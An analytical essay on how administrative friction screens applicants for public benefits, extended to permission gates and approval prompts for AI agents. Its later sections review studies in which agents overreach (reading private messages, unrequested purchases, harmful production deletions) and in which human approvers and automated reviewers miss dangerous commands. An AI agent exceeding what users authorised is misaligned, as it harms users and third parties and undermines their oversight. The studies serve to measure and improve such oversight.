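A minor obstacle can deter more people than the time it takes would explain. Between 2000 and 2014, the US Social Security Administration, which runs disability benefits, closed 125 of its 1,230 field offices. People could still apply by phone, online or at another office. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas where it closed later. They found that a closing reduced applications by 10 percent and the number of people receiving benefits by 16 percent.

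Because the number of recipients fell proportionally more than the number of applications, the closings made targeting worse by the program's own standards. Suppose 100 people in an area apply and 50 qualify. After a closing, 90 apply and 42 qualify. If the people who still applied had the same chances as before, eight of the ten who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before the closing. Eight may be too high, since some people may have applied without an official's help and failed because they filled in the forms badly.

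The closings most affected people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. These people could still have been in great need, even if they were not the sickest. Finkelstein cites later work by Deshpande and Lockwood, who found that whether people received disability benefits was related to their consumption as well as their health, especially among those with less severe conditions.

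Closing an office lengthened the trip to the nearest open one by about 10 minutes by car or 36 minutes by public transport. Finkelstein notes that the longer trip could explain the drop in applications only if applicants valued their time implausibly highly. Applicants may have concluded that the whole process would be more trouble than they had thought. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at neighbouring offices mattered more than the longer trip or the loss of information.

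The layout of a letter can affect who claims a benefit. In an experiment that Finkelstein summarises, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) studied the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the American government pays to people with low earnings. About a quarter of those eligible don't claim it, and on average they miss out on more than a month's income. The researchers varied the notices that the tax authority sent to 35,000 Californians who had filed a tax return, appeared to be eligible and had not responded to an earlier reminder.

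Of the people sent a simple notice and a short worksheet, 23 percent responded. A more complicated notice lowered the response rate by 6 percentage points, and a longer worksheet lowered it by 4. Together they lowered it by 9 points, to about 14 percent. The credit was worth the same whichever version people received, but the complicated versions put off the poorest people most. Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir would have predicted this, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people carefully weigh a month's income against a few minutes of reading.

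Better letters do not always help. Linos and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of message on 1.5 million people who had not filed for the same credit, and almost none had any effect. Finkelstein suggests that the results differed because the people in the two studies had different amounts of work left to do. Those in Bhargava and Manoli's experiment had already filed a tax return and needed to complete only one more form, while those in Linos's study still had to file the return.

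An experiment on college aid by Bettinger and colleagues (2012) supports this explanation. While some low-income families were having their taxes prepared, the researchers offered them an estimate of the student aid they could get. The estimate alone had no effect. When the tax preparer also helped them complete the aid form on the spot, more families applied for aid and more students went to college. So removing a minor obstacle can make a large difference to people who have nearly finished, but it does little for people who still have most of the work to do.

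### Food stamps

Several studies have looked at food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, and they disagree about whom its hassles turn away.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's experiment, which they later used to estimate misperception, included about 30,000 Americans aged 60 or over who had Medicaid and probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. One group heard nothing. Another received a letter saying that they probably qualified, and a third received a similar letter with an offer of help over the phone. Within nine months, 6 percent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those sent only the letter and 18 percent of those also offered help.

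Most of the difference in enrollment between the letter alone and the letter with help came from the trouble of applying. About three in ten people in each group called, but 60 percent of callers applied when help was available and only 31 percent when it wasn't. The extra enrollees were less needy than the people who signed up without any contact. They were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits. The ordinary procedure had therefore been keeping out less needy people, as defenders of ordeals would hope, although those who underestimated the benefit may still have lost by it.

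People who receive a benefit must usually prove repeatedly that they still qualify. In *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, Moynihan describes how eligible people miss deadlines, lose paperwork or get confused by the rules. Moynihan also notes that a recent American law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, adds new burdens to Medicaid and food stamps.

Homonoff and Somerville (2021) studied one of these checks, the interview that food stamp recipients must complete to renew their benefits. The welfare agency assigned interview dates at random, which makes this an unusually clean test of friction. Recipients with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview and were less likely to renew. According to Finkelstein, the households that lost their benefits because of a later date were at least as needy as the average household. About three quarters of the households that failed to renew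 enrolled again soon afterward, so the agency often had to process a new application from a family it had just removed.

Joining and renewing can turn away opposite kinds of people, even under the same system. In 2007 Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare system, and the company replaced local caseworkers, whom people had met face to face, with a website and call centres. People faced long phone waits, technical faults and less tolerance for mistakes. The state extended the new system to about two thirds of its counties before stopping in 2009 because it performed so badly. Wu and Meyer (2023) used the uneven rollout to study its effects and found large falls in enrolment in food stamps, Medicaid and cash welfare.

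New applicants who gave up were less needy than average, while existing recipients who dropped out were needier. Those recipients had lower incomes and less education, received larger benefits and were more likely to be disabled. This may be because people have to decide to apply, and those with little to gain may decide against it. Existing recipients can lose a benefit without deciding to, through a missed call or a mistake on a form. People who struggle with phones and forms would then be at the greatest risk, however much they needed the money.

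Unrath's *Targeting, Screening, and Retention* (2024) followed 16 million people who received food stamps in California between 2005 and 2023. More than half of new recipients left within a year, by the time their first full renewal was due, and most households that left still appeared to have incomes low enough to qualify. But in months when households had to report their circumstances, those with incomes above the limit were about three times as likely to leave as those below it.

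Both findings can be true because eligible households greatly outnumber ineligible ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 households are eligible, and 10 percent of eligible households and 30 percent of ineligible ones leave in a reporting month. Then 90 eligible households and 30 ineligible ones leave. The report removes ineligible households at three times the rate of eligible ones, but three quarters of the households it removes are eligible.

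In 2013 California began requiring a report every six months instead of every three. The share of households that stayed for at least six months rose by more than 11 percent, with the largest increases among those least likely to have trouble affording food. The more frequent reports had therefore improved targeting. Unrath still concludes that California was right to drop them, because processing them cost far more than the better targeting saved.

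These results may differ from those of Indiana and the interview study partly because recipients had to do different things. A household that earns too much has a reason not to send in an income report, since an honest answer would end its benefits, but a late interview date or a busy phone line is no harder on it than on any other household. This explanation is a guess, and the studies also measured need in different ways. Finkelstein calls the evidence on targeting mixed and says researchers need to better understand when and why ordeals turn away people with more or less need.

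### Documents that honest applicants already have

Ordeals can also target people trying to cheat. In 2020 the US government set up the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered businesses pandemic loans and eventually cost $814 billion. Businesses did not have to repay loans they spent on wages and certain other costs. At first the government largely took applicants at their word. In the University of Virginia's *Pandemic Relief Efforts Help Prove Need for Stricter Applications*, Gingerich, a political scientist who studied the program, said that people seeking food assistance faced stricter checks than businesses seeking $2 million.

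In January 2021 the government limited second loans to businesses whose revenue had fallen by more than 25 percent. Businesses asking for more than $150,000 had to send proof, such as bank statements or tax forms, with the application. Those asking for less had to keep the documents but did not have to send them.

*Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) used records of nearly 11.5 million loans to study the rule's effects. It compared businesses whose first loan was above $150,000 with those whose first loan was smaller, looking for signs of fraud such as a loan larger than allowed for the business's number of employees, or several loans in the same phase of the program. These signs do not prove fraud, and they would miss a business that took a loan of the right size but misspent it.

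The rule lowered the chance of an overpayment by half a percentage point, which is 63 percent of the average rate in the comparison group. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the rule reduced overpayments by $744 million, or about $3,500 for each business it affected.

The rule put little burden on honest businesses, because any business that pays its taxes should already have the documents. About 90 percent of the businesses with a large first loan and no sign of fraud asked for more than $150,000 again. The burden was much greater for dishonest businesses, because sending documents risked giving officials evidence against them. The rule also gave the government information, so it was not a pure ordeal.

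Most of the suspect businesses stayed in the program but asked for less money. The number of loans at or just under $150,000 jumped after the rule took effect, and businesses with earlier signs of fraud were especially likely to take them. The smaller loans saved the government money, but a dishonest business could still get up to $150,000 without sending any proof.

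## Does the theory carry over from public benefits to permission to delegate?

Deterring someone who barely wants a public benefit saves the government money it can spend on others. If a user who barely wants an AI agent gives up on the settings menu that grants it permission, the provider saves a little computing, but no money is freed for anyone else.

Friction that stops a user from delegating may spare society the external harm the agent would have done. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model users who let agents operate their accounts on shopping sites and other platforms. Some of the risks, such as privacy leaks and overloaded systems, fall on the platform, on the people the agent deals with, or on users who never delegated. Zhang and Xu show that if users alone decide whether to delegate, the agent's maker will generally invest too little in safety, because it pays the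 full cost of a safer agent but gets only part of the benefit. Liability rules or certification could correct this, and friction might also help if it keeps out the right people.

Harm is much harder to predict than the cost of a benefit. A welfare office knows roughly what a household will receive, but nobody knows in advance whose agent will forward a confidential file. People who give up on an agent still write emails and sometimes send them to the wrong address, so friction can prevent only the extra harm from using the agent. If they switch to another company's agent with fewer safeguards, the friction may not prevent any harm.

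### When users delegate and when society gains

Suppose an agent is worth *v* to a user, who expects it to be worth *v + m*. Here *m* is the user's misperception, which is positive if they overrate the agent and negative if they underrate it. Delegating also causes expected external harm of *h*. As in the two-type model, friction of *c* costs a user with sensitivity *β* an amount *βc*. The user delegates if

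v + m > βc

and society gains from it if

v > h + βc

If users judge the agent correctly and harm nobody, *m* and *h* are both zero, and friction can only waste their time or keep them from something useful.

For a marginal user, *v + m* just equals *βc*. If a little more friction makes them quit, they lose *v* and avoid a cost of *v + m*, so they gain *m*, and everyone else gains *h*. Deterring this user therefore produces a total gain of *m + h*. Here *h* corresponds to the government's saving in the benefits model.

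The gain from people quitting must also outweigh the added burden on everyone who stays. Suppose 920 people use an agent, and one more unit of friction makes 20 of them quit. The other 900 each bear an extra unit of burden, so the change is worthwhile only if harm plus overrating averages more than about 45 units per person among the 20 who quit. If those 20 each underrated the agent by 30 units, their average harm would have to exceed about 75.

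When everyone feels friction equally, the users who expect the least from the agent leave first. Losing them helps society only if they are harmful or mistaken. The nearest evidence comes from health insurance, where people also differ in how much they want coverage and how much it costs others to provide it.

### One extra step in Massachusetts

*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2022) studies a Massachusetts program that gave free health insurance to adults with incomes below the poverty line. Applicants filled in a six-page form, often with help from a social worker or medical staff. The state then wrote to those it approved, asking them to choose a plan by phone, online or by post. If someone didn't reply within 14 days, the state chose a plan for them. In fiscal year 2010, the state was short of money after the recession and stopped choosing plans for people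 who didn't reply, so they got no insurance.

New enrolment fell by 33 percent compared with a slightly better-off group that the change didn't affect. It jumped back up when the state briefly restored automatic enrolment later that year, then fell again when that ended. Earlier research suggests that raising premiums by about $470 a year would have had a similar effect.

Shepard and Wagner think people probably ignored the letter because of inattention and confusion. People were less likely to respond if the program's address for them didn't match the one on their medical claims, or if they had just left Medicaid, which didn't require them to choose. When the state stopped choosing for people, the number who picked a plan stayed the same, so trust in the state's choice wasn't why they had ignored the letter. Too much choice wasn't the reason either, since 34 percent failed to respond even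 in areas with only one plan.

Before the change, the state recorded who had chosen a plan and who had been enrolled automatically, so Shepard and Wagner could see whom the extra step would exclude.

| | Chose a plan | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Men aged 19 to 34 | 29% | 41% |
| Any chronic illness | 64% | 43% |
| Average income as a share of the poverty line | 25% | 20% |
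| Living in a highly disadvantaged area | 32% | 40% |
| Medical costs per month | $408 | $228 |

The people who didn't respond were younger, healthier and poorer. Healthy people tend to value insurance less, so the extra step worked by the usual test of an ordeal. Shepard and Wagner estimated the difference in value from the choices of better-off people of the same age, sex and health who had to pay premiums. They put the value of insurance at $128 a month for people who chose a plan and $93 for those who didn't. The social value, which includes what private hospitals saved on unpaid bills, was $216 and $143 respectively.

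But healthy people are also cheap to insure. Net of what the government would otherwise have spent on uninsured patients, the public cost was $255 a month for people who chose a plan and $142 for those who didn't. A dollar of public money bought about 85 cents of social value for the first group and a full dollar for the second. The extra step kept out the people on whom public money was better spent, which Shepard and Wagner call "backward sorting".

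They measure how well an ordeal targets by taking the difference in value between the people it lets in and the people it keeps out, then subtracting the difference in cost:

(216 − 143) − (255 − 142) = 73 − 113 = −40

An ordeal that screens out people who value a benefit less can therefore still do harm, if those people also cost less to serve and the difference in cost is larger than the difference in value. Shepard and Wagner calculate how much costs rise with each extra dollar of value across the whole population, and call this the "adverse selection tax". It equals the correlation between value and cost, multiplied by the standard deviation of cost and divided by the standard deviation of value. In their main estimate this is 0.69 × 246 / 156, or about 109 percent, so each extra dollar of value came with about $1.09 of extra cost. That more than cancelled the advantage of admitting people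 who valued insurance more.

When value and cost rise together, the best policy is also more likely to be admitting everyone or no one. In the main estimate, enrolling everyone was best if society valued a dollar of benefit to these poor adults at more than $1.30, and enrolling nobody was best if it valued that dollar at less than $1. In between, it was best to insure only the people who didn't respond, which was the opposite of what the extra step did.

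These results depend on an estimate of how much people wanted insurance that was free to all of them. If the people who didn't respond were the least interested within each age, sex and health group, the step looks much better. Under the most extreme version of this assumption, the cost difference cancels only 58 percent of the value difference.

By the same reasoning, an ordeal works better than the standard theory suggests if the people who want something least also cost the most to serve. Ordeals can also work well when everyone costs the same, as in Shepard and Wagner's example of free chlorine solution for treating water.

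### Do the users who gain most also do the most harm?

For delegation, external harm replaces medical costs, and it may rise with the value of the agent to its user for a similar reason. The people who gain most from an agent may be those who give it the widest access. A shop owner who connects an agent to email, customer records and a bank account saves hours a week, but each connection gives the agent another way to harm someone. A retired teacher who uses an agent to renew library books gains little, and the agent has little opportunity to harm anyone.

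Suppose the shop owner gains 50 from using the agent and the expected harm is 60, while the teacher gains 8 and the expected harm is 1. Without friction, their combined use produces a net loss of 3. If friction imposes a burden of 10 on each of them, the teacher gives up and the shop owner carries on, so the net loss grows to 20.

This link between value and harm is only a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to other people. If most users are this selective, those who rely heavily on an agent may not do much more harm than others.

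How well users check the agent's work matters too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The employer loses more than the worker if the task fails. In the paper's main example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent, but working by hand takes effort. With these values, the model gives the following results for three workers.

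| | Effort of doing the task by hand | Share of AI errors the worker finds | Worker's gain from delegating | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checker | 2.5 | none | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| Good checker | 2.5 | about 80% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Poor checker who finds the task hard | 4.5 | none | 3.1 | −1.3 |

If only the first two workers existed, a friction of 2 would stop the poor checker, whose delegation hurts the employer, while still letting the good checker delegate. But the third worker gains more from delegating than the good checker does, so any uniform friction high enough to stop the third worker would also stop the good checker.

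The third worker may be common. For example, someone who can't program has a lot to gain from a programming agent but little ability to spot its mistakes. None of these workers is confused about the AI, and each makes the choice that is best for them. The harm arises because the employer bears most of the loss when a task fails.

### An example with three kinds of users

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a company has 100 users of three kinds, who all judge the agent's value correctly.

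| | Number | Value to each user | External harm from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Casual | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| Careless | 20 | 30 | 60 |

With no friction, everyone delegates. The experts add 1,600 (40 × 40) to total welfare, the casual users add 280 (40 × 7), and the careless users subtract 600 (20 × 30). If the company could identify the careless users and refuse them, total welfare would be 1,880. The company can't tell who they are, so it considers adding friction.

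| | Who delegates | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | everyone | 1,280 |
| Friction that costs everyone 10 | expert and careless | 400 |
| Friction that costs everyone 31 | expert | 360 |
| A test that costs careless users 35 and everyone else 2 | expert and casual | 1,720 |

Friction of 10 drives out the casual users, who were doing almost no harm. The careless users stay because the agent is worth 30 to them and most of the harm falls on other people. Everyone who stays also loses 10 to the friction.

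Friction of 31 removes the careless users. Before subtracting the burden, the experts alone produce 1,600, compared with 1,280 when everyone delegates. But the 40 experts bear a total burden of 40 × 31 = 1,240, which leaves only 360. A company that looked only at incidents would still consider the friction a success, because total harm falls from 1,640 to 400.

The test does better because careless users find it much harder than everyone else does. To beat free access in this example, its burden must be more than 30 for careless users and less than 7.5 for everyone else, so careless users must be at least four times as sensitive to it. A test that asked users to find a mistake in an agent's plan might achieve this if careless users had to retake it several times, but a test of typing speed would not. If a test is badly designed, careless users may even pass it faster than careful users by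 guessing.

Some health insurers use a similar kind of targeted friction by requiring approval before they will pay for certain expensive drugs. Shepard and Wagner mention research that found the savings from this exceeded the costs. They add that programs rarely aim ordeals at costly people, because in health care this means making life harder for the sick. A test that is harder for people who use an agent carelessly is less objectionable.

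Zhang and Xu reach a similar conclusion about certifying agents rather than users. In their model, a certification standard separates agent makers because compliance is cheaper for the more capable ones. But they warn that the standard is useful only if it measures real risk. If it is needlessly costly or opaque, it becomes a barrier to entry and no longer screens for safety.

### Users who expect too much

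The older Americans in Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's experiment probably underrated food stamps. Someone who overrates an AI agent makes the opposite mistake, and friction can keep them from acting on it.

Huang and colleagues consider a worker who thinks the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65 percent. Suppose this worker can't spot the AI's errors but is quick at the task, needing only 1 unit of effort to do it by hand. In their model, the worker delegates because they expect a payoff of 3.8 from delegating and 3.5 from working by hand, but delegating is actually worth only 3.1 to them. With friction of 0.4 on delegating, they would do the task themselves, leaving them 0.4 better off and the employer 2.3 better off.

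In the three-group example, suppose the careless users still expect a value of 30 but get only 5. Welfare with no friction falls from 1,280 to 780. Welfare with the test remains 1,720, because the careless users still stay away, so the test's advantage over free access rises from 440 to 940. Uniform friction of 31 still gives only 360. It would beat free access only if each careless user actually lost more than 16 by using the agent, perhaps because the agent damaged their own files.

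But overrating can also make people harder to deter. Suppose the agent is actually worth 30 to the careless users, but they expect 55. A test that imposes a burden of 35 on them no longer keeps them out. They take it, delegate and do the same harm, and welfare falls to 420, compared with 1,280 without any friction. Uniform friction high enough to stop them would also stop the experts, who expect only 50.

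Friction screens people by the benefit they expect, so it tends to keep the most optimistic users. If an agent is worth 20 to each of two people, but one expects 15 and the other expects 40, friction of 18 will turn away only the first, who would have gained from delegating even with the friction. The second will stay, although their estimate is less accurate.

It isn't clear that most users overrate agents. Pochampally and An describe "delegation regret", in which users are unhappy that an agent went further than they would have authorised, even though it made no error. Users who fail to foresee such overreach probably expect too much of agents. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible mistakes make people distrust even an algorithm that outperforms the alternative. Someone whose agent once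 booked the wrong hotel may avoid it for years after it has improved.

The same person may also overrate an agent for some tasks and underrate it for others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites frameworks in which people's willingness to delegate a task depends on their motivation, their trust, and the task's difficulty and risk. A single entry gate can't adjust to these differences.

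### What a provider would have to measure

A provider that wants to use friction as a screen needs to know the value each user gets from the agent, the harm they do and how sensitive they are to the friction. It also needs to know how these are related across users, which averages can hide. Suppose two companies each have 100 users and differ only in which users do harm. At both, the agent is worth 50 to half of the users and 10 to the other half, and half of the users do 40 of harm while the rest do none.

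| | Welfare with no friction | Welfare with friction that costs everyone 11 |
|---|---|---|
| High-value users do the harm | 1,000 | −50 |
| Low-value users do the harm | 1,000 | 1,950 |

The same friction nearly doubles welfare at one company and makes it negative at the other, even though a survey of average value and a count of total incidents would give the same results at both.

Finkelstein makes a similar point about public benefits. She says researchers need to know how people's mistakes vary with the costs they impose on others, and that she and Notowidigdo might have designed a different experiment if they had understood this earlier. For agents, researchers also need to measure how users' sensitivity to friction varies with both, because the test in the three-group example works only if the careless users are the ones who find it hard.

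Asking users how much they trust an agent won't be enough, because *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that people's stated trust can differ from how much they actually rely on AI. Varying the friction at random and seeing who stops delegating would be better, but it still wouldn't show how burdensome the friction is. In Massachusetts, the extra step excluded a third of new enrollees, yet choosing a plan seems to have been little trouble for the rest. If it had been a real burden, some of them would have let the state choose while they could. The people who missed out weren't indifferent either, since Shepard and Wagner estimate that the insurance they lost was worth roughly $550 to $1,300 over a typical year.

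A setting that is off by default could work the same way. It might exclude many people who never think to look for it, while taking those who do only a few seconds to turn on. The number of people excluded would then greatly overstate the burden on those who turn it on, and would be a poor measure of how much the others had lost.

Harm is the hardest of these to measure, because people who give up on an agent leave no incidents to count. A provider could randomly give 10,000 people easy access and another 10,000 a harder gate, then compare the two groups. Suppose 9,000 people delegate in the first group and cause 30 serious incidents, while 8,000 delegate in the second and cause 28. The harder gate would have deterred 1,000 people and prevented two incidents, while the people who got through it caused 3.5 incidents per 1,000. The people it deterred would therefore have been safer, on average,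 than those who got through. But with so few incidents, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The provider would need a much larger experiment, or a good measure of near misses, to tell whether the gate was deterring the riskier people.

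## Do permission prompts stop the actions they are meant to stop?

Permission prompts are easier to test than gates, because a provider can't easily find out what harm people would have done if a gate had let them in. With a prompt, a researcher can show people an action they ought to refuse and count the refusals. In several such tests from 2026, people refused between about 14% and almost 90% of the bad actions.

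### One dangerous command in a coding session

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, it compared the model that reviews actions with people clicking through permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

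Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The real command stayed the same, so approving the prompt did no damage. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The published counts also show how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
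|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated review allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model missed. Adding their judgement to the model's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fading attention is the obvious explanation, but the late group could also include more careless people, because someone who reaches a fiftieth prompt may have been clicking quickly from the start.

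The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer about to lose unsaved work would probably read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The gap is so large that only a big distortion would reverse the result, but the rate among people working on their own files may be far from 13.6 percent.

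A catch rate also doesn't measure how often a reviewer refuses safe actions, and someone who refused everything would catch every danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version of auto mode. The model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, and it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do sometimes catch overreach. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

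The programmer Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that a model does better than people who must constantly click "OK", but he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent that Anthropic reported in March. The company thinks this suggests that many people click by reflex. But the rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands, almost the same as someone who approved everything without reading it.

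Users are much more willing to object to a plan than to a permission prompt. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that users will push back when they have an opinion, but plans and permission prompts differ in more than the attention they receive. A plan describes a whole piece of work before it starts, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. Few users have such a preference about a routine action like listing the files in a folder.

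Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database would count as level 7. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

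This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the safety system selected the sessions. People may keep manual approval because they work on sensitive systems. Differences in flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each, but the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 6.3 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for auto mode, even though neither mode was safer.

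### Standing rules that send the question back

Most people who use agents for travel and email are not programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to getting to the airport. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

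Yan compared three permission designs. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

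| | Approve every action | Automated review, then the user | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They also blocked about 14 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the agent complete nearly all required actions.

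Automated review had a different role here than in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's model could allow an action or refer it to the user, but it couldn't block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions, so people made every decision behind the 53.9 percent. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the ride to the airport and two deletions that the day's tasks required.

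The standing rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to later prompts. Of the 140 rules that participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

However, choosing "ask" doesn't fully explain the result, because the people prompted for every action were in effect using "ask" throughout, and they let through only 40 percent of the overreach they saw. The standing-rules group let through 67 percent of what they saw. If that group had been as strict when prompted, it would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach, slightly more than the group prompted for every action.

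Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. Anyone who had told the agent never to spend money didn't see the prompt for travel insurance, so the people who did see it may have been more willing to buy. Of the 31 rule-setters who saw the prompt, 19 approved it. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if the four who didn't see it had all refused, 54 percent of the rule-setters would have bought insurance, compared with 35 percent of those asked to approve every action. Fatigue isn't a good explanation either, since the rule-setters saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

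Before the simulated day, participants also answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone later got a prompt for a kind of action they had said the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details. Every private-data action in the study was overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked nothing useful there. Yet 23 of the 35 participants who set rules chose "ask", though they couldn't have known that no useful request of this kind would come.

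Overreach is not always harmful, so the 59.6 percent block rate is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few travellers would mind. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68 percent of overreach. The action they refused most often was a public post saying they were travelling, which 79 percent blocked.

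The simulation put no real money or messages at stake and lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. Yan also recruited some participants later for the standing-rules group alone, but in the original random sample, the gap between that group and the people who approved everything was similar, at 25 points. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a provider can't rely on users to notice that one design protects them less.

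### Why catch rates differ so much

Other tests produced higher catch rates than Anthropic's. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) compared different wordings of a prompt in an experiment with 80 volunteers.

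| | Bad actions among those shown | Decisions per person | Bad actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 50 or more in some sessions | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters, all threats | about a third | about 10 per game | about 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that states the consequence | 6 of 12 | 12 | 76% |

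The studies differ in who took part and what counted as a bad action, among other things, so the table can't isolate any one cause. But bad actions were common in every test where people caught a large share of them. Someone who has just refused two requests out of five has good reason to examine the sixth. In ordinary use, a person may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing a harmful one, or may never see one.

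In the game, players caught 88 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer. Testers in Anthropic's coding study caught only 14 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Unreadable text can't explain much of that gap. Fatigue can't explain most of it either, because the testers caught only 17 percent even early in the session.

The main difference was probably that the players were looking for threats, which was the point of the game, while the testers were trying to get through a coding task and the prompts interrupted them. The players may also have known or cared more about security. Their vigilance also led to false alarms. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

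These results suggest that a company can't estimate how well its prompts work by giving employees a short test full of dangerous commands, because such a test measures whether people can recognise danger when they are looking for it. A better test would slip a rare fake dangerous command into normal work, as Anthropic did, but with people using their own accounts and files.

### Habituation before AI agents

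Researchers described habituation long before AI agents existed. Mackworth's experiments showed that people get worse at noticing rare signals when they monitor for a long time. Later research found a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after it has repeatedly been false.

Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. A 2012 study found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. More encouragingly, research on browser warnings found that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it. Hospitals have a similar problem with "alert fatigue", in which doctors who see many unimportant drug warnings start dismissing every warning.

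Users are likely to become habituated to agents' permission prompts because the prompts look alike, arrive often and nearly always concern something harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

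These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are. But in the same survey, about 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. If that is true, people may still pay some attention to a deletion prompt after they have stopped paying attention to prompts for routine commands.

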